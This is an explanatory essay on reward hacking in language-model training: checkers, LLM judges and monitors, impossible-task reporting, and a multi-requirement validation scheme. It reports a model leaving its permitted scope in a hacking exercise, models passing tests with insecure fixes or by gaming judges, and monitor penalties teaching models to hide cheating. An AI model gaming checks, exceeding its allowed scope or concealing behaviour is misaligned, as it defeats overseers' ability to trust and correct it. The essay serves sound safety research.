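Gray Swan, a security startup, tested Beam before its release. When Beam could complete a hacking exercise within the permitted scope, it stayed within that scope in all five attempts. When it could succeed only by leaving the scope, it left it in four of five. In 6 of 44 attempts, it also adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. The samples are small and the results don't show what Beam's training rewarded, but a developer can evidently take considerable care over its checkers and still release a model that takes forbidden shortcuts.

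### When the extra check is another model

Reflection's judge and the Qwen team's monitor are both language models, so a policy may learn to exploit them as it would a reward model.

The Qwen team saw this happen when it trained a model to build web pages. Some of its judges graded pages from screenshots, with or without the source code. The model learned to raise its scores from these judges by writing longer and longer code. Another judge graded what happened when a program clicked and typed on the running page. Training with this judge kept code length stable and gave better results on test tasks.

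The team had more trouble judging complete software projects. Its evaluating agent sometimes repaired a project's bugs before grading it, or dismissed a failed test as unimportant. With the fourth version of its instructions, the agent chose among up to four attempts at each project, and 67.4% of the time it picked the one that scored highest on the project's own tests. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered this to 59.6%. Using a stronger model as the judge helped, but the best one, Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 70.4%.

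Penalizing what a monitor sees can also teach a model to hide it.

As with the copied median fix, the share of cheats a monitor has to catch depends on how often honest work passes. In the Qwen team's data, attempts that didn't retrieve a solution passed about 59.4% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard, retrieval would lose its advantage once the monitor caught about 18% of successful retrievals. On an impossible task, honest work always gets a reward of 0, so cheating keeps its advantage unless the monitor catches every case.

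### Is patching bound to fail?

Pessimists about reward design, who doubt that even a reward for winning at Go is perfectly specified, expect all these repairs to fail under enough optimization. In their view, a hack is a true optimum of the reward the developers wrote, and training finds the intended behaviour only because it starts nearby. Each repair makes the route to the hack harder to find but doesn't remove it, and longer tasks have more of these routes.

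Pessimists think the deeper problem is a lack of information. Developers can't list every unacceptable shortcut in advance. A learned judge can generalize from examples, but it is trained on a limited number of human labels, while the policy can produce as many new attempts for it to grade as the training run allows.

But with pass/fail rewards, a policy that always writes a working median function already earns the maximum, so a hack can only match it. Hacking earns more only where honest attempts sometimes fail. That includes most tasks useful for training, since a policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes. The incentive to hack is smaller on tasks the policy usually solves honestly and greatest on tasks with no honest solution.

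One proposed remedy is to let the model report that a task is impossible. The report would have to include checkable evidence, such as the name of a missing file. The model would also state how likely the report is to succeed, and a Brier score would penalize it for overconfidence. Developers could also include tasks they know are impossible and penalize a model that doesn't report them.

The reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible can be small. Suppose a cheat would pass an impossible task 95% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of successful cheats. Cheating then earns 0.095 on average, so reporting is better if it earns 0.1. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of false reports, a false report earns 0.02 on average, and an honest attempt is better whenever it has more than a 2% chance of success. These averages leave out GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group, which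 could make an uncaught cheat count for much more than a report.

ImpossibleBench gives this proposal some support, since GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task and stop. That experiment changed only the options available to a model that was already trained, so it doesn't show whether models would learn to use such reports honestly in training.

### Many separate requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also think that a single reward can rarely express everything people want. They propose describing it through a large collection of separate requirements. Each requirement has a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the model does, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. If T is a distribution over requirements, the goal is to find a model h that minimizes

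P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T and x drawn from D

Here E is the average over situations and P is the probability over requirements, so the formula gives the chance that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement.

For the median task, the requirements might include returning correct results for lists of even length, leaving the caller's list in its original order, and not editing the test file. A model gets no credit for exceeding a threshold, so extra accuracy on even-length lists can't compensate for editing the tests.

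Developers would train on some requirements and use others to validate the finished model. Suppose they draw 120 new requirements and measure the model's loss, which ranges from 0 to 1, on 35 new examples of each. If the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements in T, the model has less than a 5% chance of passing all 120 checks.

The general formulas, rounded up, are

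number of requirements = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2γ²)

where ε is the share of serious violations that developers will tolerate, γ is how far the loss must exceed the threshold to count as serious, and δ is the chance of passing a model that has too many. Here ε and δ are both 0.05 and γ is 0.1. With 35 examples, a check detects a serious violation at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements have one, each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing the model, and it is unlikely to escape 120 times.

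The probability that a model that passes is acceptable also depends on how many unacceptable models the developers test, so the bound doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. Measuring how much worse the model does on requirements in general than on the training requirements takes more data. In the worst case, halving the permitted error in that estimate takes about four times as many requirements.

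The guarantee assumes that developers settle on the model before testing it and draw requirements independently from the chosen distribution. If they use the results to change the model, they need further independent tests. The distribution also can't contain a requirement nobody thought of, so passing every check doesn't show whether the model meets it. Each requirement needs its own way of measuring the loss. If that measurement gives a lookup table the same loss as a working function, the validation won't distinguish them.

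Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing the distribution is an open problem. They suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, but note that it might overlook the same things as the model it tests. They also leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it will satisfy ones it hasn't seen. Their proposal would help developers detect a bad result, but it doesn't yet include a method for training a model to avoid one.

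### Which policies does a checker have to withstand?

One practical reply to the pessimists is that a checker only has to withstand the policies that training reaches. Turner's view of rewards as tools fits this argument, and some small models in training experiments barely used the loopholes available to them. The validation bound is similarly narrow, since it covers only the one finished model that was tested.

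This reply is convincing against the argument that patching must fail in the limit, because no training run has unlimited optimization power, but it is a weaker reason to trust a particular checker. Developers don't know in advance which policies a run will reach, and more training or a stronger starting model can bring new ones within reach. In the Qwen team's run without a monitor, clean solutions collapsed late, so a check halfway through could have missed the problem.

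Developers can still keep up if they notice new hacks quickly and repair the checker before the next round of training. OpenAI's account suggests how hard this can be. The company found some of the cheating it had rewarded in training only after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a better checker in the next run could not undo the attack.
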